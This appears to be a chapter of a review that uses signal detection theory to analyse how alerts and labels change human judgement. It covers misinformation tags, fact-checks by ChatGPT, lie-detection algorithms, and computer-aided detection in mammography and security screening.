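In May 2017, 2,561 Americans rated the accuracy of nine political headlines from 1 to 4. Three were true, including one about Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and six were false, including one claiming that Donald Trump had plagiarised *Bee Movie* in his inaugural speech. Some participants first read a general warning modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Some also saw a tag under four of the false headlines, which read either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false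 by Snopes.com and PolitiFact".

False headlines had an average rating of 1.96 with no warning and no tags. The table shows how much each message on its own changed the ratings. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Message | Tagged false headlines | Untagged false headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | – | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | +0.02* | +0.06* |
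| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | +0.04* | +0.03* |

The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones, so it only added suspicion. The tags lowered belief more, and only in the headlines that carried them. People who saw no message rated false headlines at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. This fell to 19% with a "Disputed" tag and 16% with a "Rated false" tag.

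Adding the general warning to the tags did not make the tags work better. But when people also saw "Rated false" tags, the warning no longer lowered their belief in true headlines. Perhaps they directed their suspicion at the tagged headlines instead.

The experiment supports the prediction, but it was an easy test for the tags because Clayton and colleagues never put one on a true headline. When labels are always right, readers can raise their measured discrimination just by following them. Suppose a reader can't tell true headlines from false ones at all, and a fact-checker labels half of the false ones and none of the true ones. If the reader rejects every labelled headline and 30% of the rest, the hit rate is 65%, the false-alarm rate is 30% and team sensitivity is 0.91, even though the reader's own d′ among unlabelled headlines is still zero.

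Much of the research on labels can't show that team sensitivity improves. *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, combined 18 studies of labels and found an average effect of 0.72 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.05). The effect was 0.35 for political misinformation. But these studies mainly measured belief in false posts, which general distrust would also lower.

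Even a warning about a particular topic doesn't tell readers which claims on that topic are false. *Striking the balance between fake and real* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared generic and topic-specific warnings among 1,105 Americans. Some versions also explained that most information is honest. It found no overall effect on how well people told true claims from false ones, and under some conditions the warnings lowered belief in true claims.

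### What readers make of a missing label

Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post, so most false headlines will never have a label. Readers may take the missing label as a sign that someone has checked the headline and found it true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named this problem in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) and tested it with 5,271 people, who rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half of the participants saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the false headlines.

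On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.032. It also raised the perceived accuracy of untagged headlines by 0.011, with about the same increase for true and false ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline. Clayton and colleagues did not find that tags raised the perceived accuracy of untagged headlines, but their estimates were too imprecise to detect an increase as small as 0.011.

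If both effects stayed the same size, tagging fewer than about a quarter of false headlines would increase belief in false headlines overall. But the effect on untagged headlines would probably shrink if tags were rare, because readers would have less reason to think someone had checked the untagged ones.

Trusting unlabelled items more is the right response under the contingent criterion model, and Pennycook and colleagues show that a rational reader would do it too. How much more to trust them depends on what share of the false items are labelled. In their experiment, half of all headlines were false but only a third of the untagged ones were, so a reader who knew this should have trusted untagged headlines noticeably more. But if 5% of headlines are false and fact-checkers label a tenth of those, an unlabelled headline still has a 4.5% chance of being false, so the missing label is almost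 no reassurance.

In another experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across three quarters of the false headlines and told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of all headlines.

| Headlines | Would share, no stamps | Would share, "FALSE" stamps in use |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% |
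| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True | 40.9% | 44.5% |

If refusing to share counts as rejecting a headline, the group averages give a d′ of 0.30 without stamps and 0.66 with them. Among unstamped headlines, d′ was only 0.21. The gain therefore came from the information in the stamps, and people became no better at judging headlines that fact-checkers had missed. But sharing is only a rough guide to belief, since people also share things to amuse or provoke.

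A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines. These participants were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps. With both stamps in use, a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked the headline. A team that reviews AI outputs could similarly show which outputs its monitor examined and passed, and which it never examined.

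### After the labels have gone

Labels might have a lasting benefit if people remember or learn from them. In two experiments, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021, *Timing matters when correcting fake news*) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

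Tags shown after people rated a headline worked best, reducing misclassification a week later by 25.3% compared with the control group. Tags shown alongside the headline reduced it by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand made little difference, increasing it by 6.6% in one experiment and reducing it by 5.7% in the other. Tags shown afterwards raised belief in true headlines and lowered belief in false ones, so the improvement did not come only from added suspicion.

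Brashier and colleagues think that a tag works as feedback if people have already committed to an answer, and that people remember surprising feedback better. The advantage may be smaller for someone scrolling through a feed without judging each headline. The later test used the same 36 headlines, so it measured how well people remembered the answers, not whether they had become better at judging new headlines.

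An alert shown with an item can inform the decision immediately, but one shown afterwards may be easier to remember. Designers might get both benefits by asking reviewers for a provisional verdict, then showing the alert and letting them revise it, though Brashier and colleagues did not test this.

### Fact-checks by a language model

Labels from an automated system will sometimes be wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 in an experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

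ChatGPT's answers contained a lot of information:

| ChatGPT's verdict | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False | 18 | 4 |
| Unsure | 2 | 13 |
| True | 0 | 3 |

If "false" counts as a flag and any other answer counts as no flag, ChatGPT had a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a d′ of 2.12. Someone who rejected the 22 headlines it called false and accepted the other 18 would have been right 85% of the time.

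Participants who always saw the fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than those who saw none. The gap between the percentage of true headlines they believed and the percentage of false ones was 4.5 points smaller (95% confidence interval, 10.0 points smaller to 0.9 points larger). The interval practically rules out a useful improvement.

The fact-checks influenced people mainly when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong or uncertain. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines on which its verdict was uncertain rose by 9.12 points. Belief in the 18 false headlines that it identified correctly did not change significantly. These comparisons rest on very few headlines, and DeVerna and colleagues had not planned them in advance.

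Believing the "unsure" headlines more made sense, since 13 of those 15 were true. But participants couldn't have known this, because nobody had told them how often ChatGPT was right after each kind of answer. An "unsure" makes a headline slightly more likely to be true if the fact-checker rarely confirms anything, but less likely if it usually confirms true headlines.

Fact-checks written by people worked much better. They widened the gap in belief between true and false headlines by 18 points, almost entirely because readers believed more of the true ones. In signal detection terms, false alarms (disbelieving true headlines) fell while hits (disbelieving false ones) stayed about the same, so readers got better at telling true headlines from false ones and became less suspicious.

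This doesn't show that readers trust people more than machines. The human fact-checks were always right, gave a clear verdict on every headline and commented on the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues also collected those responses in 2024, about a year after the others. Clear confirmation of true headlines may explain the difference, because ChatGPT confirmed only three.

Other participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, and they also got no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When they chose to look, they were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-checks may not have caused this, because people may have chosen to see them for headlines they already found plausible.

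ChatGPT 3.5 is far less capable than current models. DeVerna and colleagues suspected that it was unsure about many true headlines because they were too recent for its training data. A model that can search the web should confirm far more of them. But better accuracy alone may not be enough, since readers made so little use of the 18 correct warnings.

### Warnings and labels on deepfake videos

Deepfakes are videos that AI has generated or altered to show something that never happened. People who aren't warned about them may fail to spot them. In an experiment by Lewis and colleagues, 32.9% of people who saw a deepfake among ordinary videos noticed something odd, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real videos, which gives a d′ of practically zero.

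Lewis and colleagues warned another group that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. According to PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*, 78.4% of this group failed to identify the fake correctly. They mistook a real video for the deepfake more often than they picked the deepfake itself, but there were four real videos to choose from and only one fake. Among people who selected just one video, 39% chose correctly, about twice the 20% expected from guessing.

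The warned viewers thus had some ability to tell the fake from the real videos, but the warning also gave them a reason to call real ones fake. We can't conclude that the warning improved their judgement, because the unwarned viewers were asked a different question, whether anything seemed odd, and weren't told to look for a fake. A fair test would ask both groups to judge each video separately.

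Labels on particular videos have a clearer effect on belief than general warnings do, but a video can still influence people who know it is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fabricated videos of politicians, while media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect. The fact-checks did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations, although the bad impression had largely faded by the end of the week. Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement* describes a University of Bristol study in which deepfakes still influenced people who believed a warning that the video was fake.

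People can remember such labels fairly well. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), 204 people watched real and fake videos of Joe Biden with labels identifying which were which. They later correctly recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos. Assuming they remembered the other real videos as fake, their d′ was 2.54 and their c was −0.27, which means they leaned towards remembering videos as fake. Because the videos were labelled, the high d′ reflects memory for the labels rather than skill at spotting deepfakes.

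### Accusing people with an algorithm's help

Calling a person a liar has social consequences that calling a headline false does not. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, studied how an algorithm's prediction changes people's willingness to make that accusation. They paid people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a language model that told the two apart with 67% accuracy.

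Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the statement's author a bonus. They earned £0.50 for a correct verdict. One group judged without an algorithm, one always saw an algorithm's prediction, and one could buy the prediction for £0.05. The rates below are derived from the published accusation and accuracy figures.

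| | Lies called lies | Honest statements called lies | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with no algorithm | 16% | 23% | −0.26 | 0.88 |
| People always shown the prediction | 37% | 24% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| People who could buy the prediction | 33% | 31% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 0.94 | −0.40 |

Without help, people rarely accused authors of lying and did no better than chance. Always showing them the prediction more than doubled the share of lies they caught and hardly changed the share of honest authors they accused, so they got better at telling lies from honest statements. Accusations rose overall from 19% to 30% of statements, which on its own would have looked like greater suspicion.

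The improvement came almost entirely from the algorithm. People who always saw its prediction accused 40% of the authors it flagged and 13% of the others. Someone who couldn't detect lies at all but accused authors at those rates would have caught 35% of lies and wrongly accused 26% of honest authors, which is close to the actual result. The predictions made people more willing to accuse flagged authors and less willing to accuse the others, but didn't noticeably improve their own ability to detect lies.

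If people had always followed the algorithm, accuracy would have risen from 56% to 67%, but they would have accused nearly half of the honest authors. People who resist an alert may therefore understand how accurate it is but want to protect those it wrongly flags.

About a third of those who could buy the prediction did so, and they accused 85% of the authors it flagged, compared with 40% among people who saw the prediction without asking for it. They accused 58% of authors overall. They were probably not unusually suspicious to begin with, because people who asked for the prediction but didn't receive it accused only 28%.

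The buyers were right 58% of the time, barely more often than the people who saw the prediction automatically. But their figures imply that they caught about 66% of lies and wrongly accused about 50% of honest authors, so they caught more lies mostly by accusing more people, including honest ones. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto it. If reviewers can choose when to consult a monitor, their employer should therefore check how often they wrongly reject sound work after consulting it, because an average over all their decisions could hide these errors.

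## What do computer marks on medical images do to radiologists' judgement?

American radiologists have worked with item alerts since 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. CAD software marks areas that might contain cancer, and the radiologist decides whether they need further tests. Cancer is the fault here, so recalling a woman with cancer for tests is a hit and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm.

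Each mark is a flag that also shows the radiologist where to look. The software can show its marks with the image, only when the radiologist asks for them, or after the radiologist has read the image without marks and reached a first verdict. The FDA requires American radiologists to read the image without marks first.

### Why the first systems disappointed

CAD spread more because insurance paid extra for it than because evidence supported it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) that American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay more for readings with CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and it eventually cost more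 than $400 million a year.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reports an experiment in which 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women with and without CAD. The women included 31 whose cancer was found only after screening had cleared them. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. These rates give a d′ (ability to tell cancers from healthy cases) of 0.49 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The value of c (reluctance to recall) fell from 0.71 to 0.45, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from greater suspicion.

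The software had marked the images of 82% of the healthy women, which explains much of this result. Marks that common are hardly better than the banner in the office example at showing which women have cancer. They could still have helped by showing where the cancer was, but they were in the right place for only 16 of the 31 cancers.

Fenton, Taplin and Carney (2007) then examined CAD in everyday use, with 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had installed it. The detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before installation to 4.20 afterwards. Recalls rose by 32% and biopsies by 20%, according to the US National Institutes of Health news release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). The researchers estimated that 156 healthy women were recalled for each additional cancer found with CAD.

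A lower criterion could account for most of this. Imaging Technology News (2007) gives the specificity before CAD as 90.2%, a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. An increase of 32% would bring that to about 13%. If the radiologists had been catching 80% of cancers, a shift in criterion of this size would by itself raise that to about 84%. MDedge reports a small rise like this, which was not statistically significant and came mostly from carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. But the area under the ROC curve was lower with CAD (0.871 compared with 0.919), so discrimination may also have got worse. Facilities with and without CAD could have differed in other ways, so the software may not have been the cause.

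Lehman and colleagues studied a larger set of newer digital images. Between 2003 and 2009, radiologists read 495,818 of these mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. The study also compared 107 radiologists' readings with CAD to the same radiologists' readings without it. The values of d′ and c below follow from the published rates.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
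| All radiologists, without CAD | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| All radiologists, with CAD | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| Radiologists who worked both ways, without CAD | 89.6% | 10.4% | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| Radiologists who worked both ways, with CAD | 83.3% | 9.3% | 2.29 | 0.18 |

In this study, CAD did not make radiologists more suspicious or better at telling cancer from non-cancer. Radiologists who read images both with and without CAD caught fewer cancers with it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that comparison, because it covers a subgroup and its confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

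Perhaps radiologists had learned to ignore the marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. A radiologist who routinely dismisses so many marks will probably dismiss the useful one too.

### One thousand mammograms with good and bad marks

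In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) ran two experiments that controlled where the computer marks fell. Everyday data can't show what a reader does when a mark is wrong, because nobody controls the marks' placement. Each experiment had 20 young adults with no background in radiology. After a short training session, they judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which had a cancer that Kunar had pasted into a healthy image.

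The marks were red boxes. They surrounded the cancer on 60 of the 100 cancerous images, were in the wrong place on 20, and were missing from 20. They also appeared at random on 225 of the 900 healthy images. Participants knew that the marks could be wrong or missing and received no feedback.

In the first experiment, the boxes appeared with the image in one condition and only on request in the other. In the second, Kunar compared showing the boxes with the image to always showing them after participants gave a first verdict, which they could then change.

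| When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: with the image | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: on request | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: with the image | 29% | No significant difference between the two conditions |
| Experiment 2: after a first verdict | 21% | |

Showing the marks after a first verdict therefore seems best, because participants missed fewer cancers with no clear rise in false alarms. Kunar recommends this order for all clinics. But d′, which measures how well participants told images with cancer from those without, did not differ overall between the two conditions of either experiment. The criterion, c, was lower when participants had looked at the image alone first, meaning they were readier to report a cancer. That would explain why they caught more cancers, but it should also have produced more false alarms. Kunar calls this mismatch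 puzzling.

The criterion result from the first experiment is also doubtful. The average rates in the table give a lower criterion (c) for marks shown with the image (−0.06) than for marks on request (+0.24). But Kunar's analysis, which calculated c separately for each kind of mark, found that it was lower for marks on request. Kunar also had to discard 14% of the data from that experiment, in which many answers came within a fifth of a second.

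The kind of mark mattered more than its timing, and its effects followed the same order in both experiments:

| | Correct mark | Wrong mark | No mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | Fewest | More | Most |
| d′ | Highest | Lowest | In between |
| c | Lowest | In between | Highest |

Participants missed fewer cancers with a wrong mark than with no mark, but their d′ was lower. A box in the wrong place made them more willing to report a cancer somewhere in the image, and boxes on healthy images increased false alarms in the same way.

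The high d′ with correct marks doesn't mean that participants had become better judges. They couldn't know which marks were correct, so sorting the images by correctness afterwards counts the software's accuracy as theirs. To measure within-alert sensitivity, Kunar would have had to compare responses to cancerous and healthy images among all the marked images, and then do the same for all the unmarked ones.

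The advantage of a first look is less certain than it appears. It came from images that contained a cancer but had the box on healthy tissue. Participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so changing a "no" to a "yes" because of the misplaced box counted as finding the cancer. They gave their second verdict in about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they were not searching the image again. Kunar thinks they trusted that the software had noticed something they had missed.

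When the boxes were correct, participants missed 11% of cancers if they saw the box after giving their verdict, compared with 6% if they saw it with the image. Kunar suggests that some people stuck to their first answer. Showing marks later could therefore increase misses when the software usually marks the right place.

### Why a wrong or missing mark leads to misses

Kunar's 2022 experiments had no condition without computer-aided detection (CAD), but earlier experiments by the same group did. People using CAD in those experiments found more cancers than people who never saw marks when the mark was correct, but missed many more when it was wrong or missing. Lehman and colleagues mention a large study in which radiologists, too, were less likely to act on visible growths that the software had not marked.

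The contingent criterion model predicts that someone who uses the marks well would show part of this effect, because in Kunar's experiments 26% of marked images contained a cancer, compared with 3% of unmarked ones.

Other causes reduce what the person sees. A bright box attracts the eye, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. People may also search less thoroughly if they expect the software to catch what they overlook. Using eye-tracking, Du-Crow and colleagues found that people who knew marks would follow looked at less of the image on their first pass than people who had no CAD. Reading the image before seeing the marks therefore doesn't guarantee an independent search.

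Showing marks only on request avoids some false alarms, but mainly because people seldom ask for them. Kunar's participants asked on 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. Kunar notes that radiologists in an earlier study also made little use of optional marks. When Kunar's participants asked and saw a false mark, they raised more false alarms than people who saw such marks automatically. Similarly, people who bought a lie detector's prediction in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment readily followed it. If software is supposed to replace a second reader, making it optional means that most images get only one reading.

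Tests of students looking for pasted-in cancers can't reliably show how often radiologists make these mistakes. Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, whereas 10% of Kunar's images showed one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Experienced radiologists may also find it easier than students do to dismiss an incorrect mark.

### Do newer systems improve judgement?

Newer aids, which learn from large collections of images, make far fewer false marks. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021), 18 American radiologists read 240 breast examinations both with and without such an aid, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The examinations used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. The aid marked suspicious places, scored each from 1 to 100,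 and rated each examination from 1 to 10.

The hit rate rose from 74.6% to 79.2%, and specificity did not fall. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.833 to 0.863 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.011 to 0.049), and 16 of the 18 radiologists improved. A lower criterion can't produce this pattern, so the radiologists discriminated better with the aid than alone. *ESR Essentials* describes an earlier experiment with ordinary mammograms in which the hit rate also rose, from 83% to 86%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 21%.

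On its own, the tomosynthesis aid had an area under the ROC curve of 0.840, about the same as the average radiologist, so radiologists using the aid did better than either alone. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the radiologists' d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.55 with the aid. If their errors were independent of the aid's, perfect use of its scores would have raised d′ to 1.96, so they achieved less than a third of the possible gain. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perfect use would have raised d′ to only 1.60, which they almost reached. We can't judge how well the radiologists used the aid without knowing how strongly the errors were correlated.

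The experiment also can't show whether the radiologists noticed more in the images or only took the scores into account. They saved the most time, about 30%, on examinations that the aid rated least suspicious, which hints that they relied on the scores. That is efficient if the rating is right, but they probably searched those images less carefully.

Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) counted how often marks changed a reader's answer in *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection*, which lets us separate the reader's contribution from the software's. Nine radiologists and nine general physicians read 312 chest X-rays, 59 of which showed a lung cancer. They marked any suspicious spot, then saw the software's marks and could revise their answer. A cancer counted as found only if the reader marked the right place. The table gives the totals for all 18 readers.

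| Reader's first verdict | Software | Occasions | Reader changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the cancer | Marked it | 217 | 117 (54%) |
| Cleared a healthy image | Marked it wrongly | 190 | 35 (18%) |
| Suspected a healthy image | No mark | 163 | 53 (33%) |
| Found the cancer | Did not mark it | 37 | 1 (3%) |

The software pointed the readers to places worth a second look, and they could often tell which of them were cancers. When they had first seen nothing on a marked image, they accepted 54% of the correct marks and 18% of the false ones, a d′ of about 1.0. They also kept all but one of the cancers they had found without the software's support, while withdrawing a third of their false suspicions.

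Overall, the hit rate rose from 49% to 60%, and the counts imply that the false-alarm rate fell slightly, from about 3.8% to 3.4%. The readers' pooled d′ rose from roughly 1.8 to 2.1, which is about the same as the software's d′ alone. The readers did no better than the software because they rejected almost half of its correct marks on cancers they had missed. People with a good aid also did no better than the aid alone in the experiments with coloured dots. Some of the changes may have come from looking a second time, since no group looked twice without marks.

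An aid can also change the image itself. Uematsu, Nakashima and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence computer-aided detection enhances synthesized mammograms*, tested software that makes suspicious features stand out in a flat image computed from tomosynthesis slices. Four radiologists had a hit rate of 72.3% with these images and 67.0% with ordinary mammograms, and specificity was about 94% with both. The software didn't mark or outline anything, so the gain must have come from what the radiologists could see in the image. However, tomosynthesis captures more than an ordinary mammogram does, so the software may not explain the whole gain. For tiny calcium deposits, which can be an early sign of cancer, the hit rate was lower with the enhanced images (73.2% compared with 80.4%). That difference was not significant, but when the radiologists also had the full set of slices, their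 hit rate was significantly lower with the enhanced images.

### Readers move towards the aid's own habits

The designer of an aid chooses how readily it raises an alert. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues tested two settings of one system in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026). The lax setting marked more areas and the strict one marked fewer. Six radiologists read chest X-rays of 375 patients without marks and then with them, and repeated this a month later with the other setting. They looked for spots or shadows in the lung, fluid around it, and air around it. Each cell in the table below gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate.

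| Finding and setting | Aid alone | Readers before marks | Readers with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung shadows, lax | 97.1% / 61.0% | 88.7% / 45.2% | 92.0% / 47.7% |
| Lung shadows, strict | 92.8% / 45.3% | 87.9% / 40.9% | 91.1% / 42.7% |
| Fluid, lax | 94.1% / 9.4% | 85.6% / 14.6% | 89.8% / 11.5% |
| Fluid, strict | 89.9% / 3.5% | 84.5% / 15.2% | 87.4% / 12.2% |
| Air, lax | 100% / 1.4% | 93.1% / 0.3% | 94.3% / 0.8% |
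| Air, strict | 100% / 1.2% | 90.8% / 0.6% | 97.7% / 0.8% |

In every row, both rates moved towards the aid's. False alarms increased where the aid raised more of them than the readers did and decreased where it raised fewer, although some of the changes for air around the lung were too small to be significant. For fluid, the aid was better than the readers on both rates, and the readers improved on both when they used it, so their discrimination clearly improved. For lung shadows, the readers discriminated better but also became more suspicious, as d′ rose by about 0.13 and c fell by a similar amount with either setting.

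In Tomiyama and colleagues' experiment, the choice between a strict and a lax setting made little difference to how much the marks increased readers' false alarms for lung shadows. The marks added 1.8 points to the false-alarm rate with the strict setting and 2.5 with the lax one. Tomiyama and colleagues emphasise that readers had higher specificity with the strict setting, where the false-alarm rate was 42.7%, compared with 47.7% with the lax one. But 4.3 points of that five-point difference were already present before the marks appeared. Seeing many marks in earlier sittings may have made readers more suspicious even before the next marks appeared, but the experiment can't show this.

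An aid can also make readers more trusting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), Swedish radiologists reread the screening mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a score and marks from a commercial system. The researchers had matched the manufacturer's alert threshold to ordinary screening. The first row of the table gives the women's original screening results.

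| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Rereading without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Rereading with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

Nobody told the study's radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and became more suspicious. Their lower d′ may be partly due to missing information, since the original radiologists also knew about earlier biopsies and symptoms. AI moved the study's radiologists about halfway back towards its own stricter criterion and improved their discrimination. However, with AI they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found only 16 they had missed, so an evaluator who counted only detected cancers would have concluded that the aid was harmful.

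The two readers mostly withdrew suspicions for which their own evidence was weak. After seeing the AI's result, one reader withdrew 30% of mild suspicions and the other 48%, but they withdrew at most 10% of stronger suspicions and almost none of the strongest. People who defer to an aid at random would not show this pattern, so the shifted criterion explains it better. Of the withdrawn suspicions, 62% were false for one reader and 69% for the other. However, the session with AI always came second, so the readers may have become stricter partly for other reasons.

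### What screening trials can show

A screening trial has to measure false alarms as well as cancers found, and follow the women long enough to learn which cancers screening missed.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. If the usual readers had reached the higher hit rate only by being quicker to suspect cancer, their false-alarm rate would have risen to about 2.6%. That is well above the 95% confidence interval in each group, 1.4% to 1.6%, so AI-supported screening was better at telling women with cancer from women without it.

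The hit rate counts only cancers that screening finds or that come to light within about two years. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening in MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while 1.55 per 1,000 appeared later with AI and 1.76 without. AI-supported screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared later, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them is evidence of better detection, but it doesn't yet show that the women benefit.

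The trial tested a whole way of working, so it did not isolate the effect of marks on a radiologist. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score decided whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious findings. About nine in ten examinations went to a single reader. The gain could have come from the marks, from giving high-risk images to two readers, or from readers being more suspicious of images they knew were high-risk. An older English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it, so it also changed two things at once.

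Other study designs come closer to separating AI's effect on radiologists from what it detects itself. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Korean study AI-STREAM, where one radiologist normally reads each image, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with no significant change in recalls. This suggests that marks can help a single reader. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD used AI as an independent reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists did not see the AI's result during their own reading, so it could not influence that reading, and any cancers that only the AI flagged were its own contribution.

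*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of what radiologists in Germany's screening programme did with AI alerts. If a radiologist judges an image normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, the system then shows an alert and marks the suspected place. This "safety net" can only add recalls, because it gives no alert about suspicious images before the radiologist has judged them. A separate feature tags unsuspicious images as normal from the start.

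Among 260,739 women screened with the system, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, fewer than one per 100 women, whereas older CAD made two to four false marks per woman. Radiologists used the alerts selectively, accepting 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The alerts were good evidence, since 38% of these recalls found a cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group. The second radiologist may have spotted some of these cancers anyway, so the alerts may have added fewer than 204 diagnoses.

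The comparison with women screened without AI is less certain, because radiologists chose when to use the system. With AI, they found 6.4 cancers and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 screened, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 without it, which looks partly like greater suspicion. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read the images and how suspicious the AI rated them, the figures were 6.7 and 37.4 with AI, and 5.7 and 38.3 without. That looks like better discrimination between women with and without cancer, but the conclusion depends on the adjustment.

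The counts also omit what happened to the women whose images triggered the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. Researchers would have to follow up these women to calculate how well radiologists told correct alerts from false ones.

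## What happens to screeners and email users when alerts are often false?

Few bags that go through an airport scanner contain a weapon, and very few events on a company's computer network are part of an attack. People are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare, so screeners and security analysts have good reason to want automated alerts. But rarity also makes most alerts false, and people who have seen many false alerts may stop acting on them.

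### People miss more of what they seldom see

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured it in 2005 by asking people to search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches of baggage, mammograms and road scenes, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

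The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who finds faults every day may therefore still miss a kind of fault that rarely occurs.

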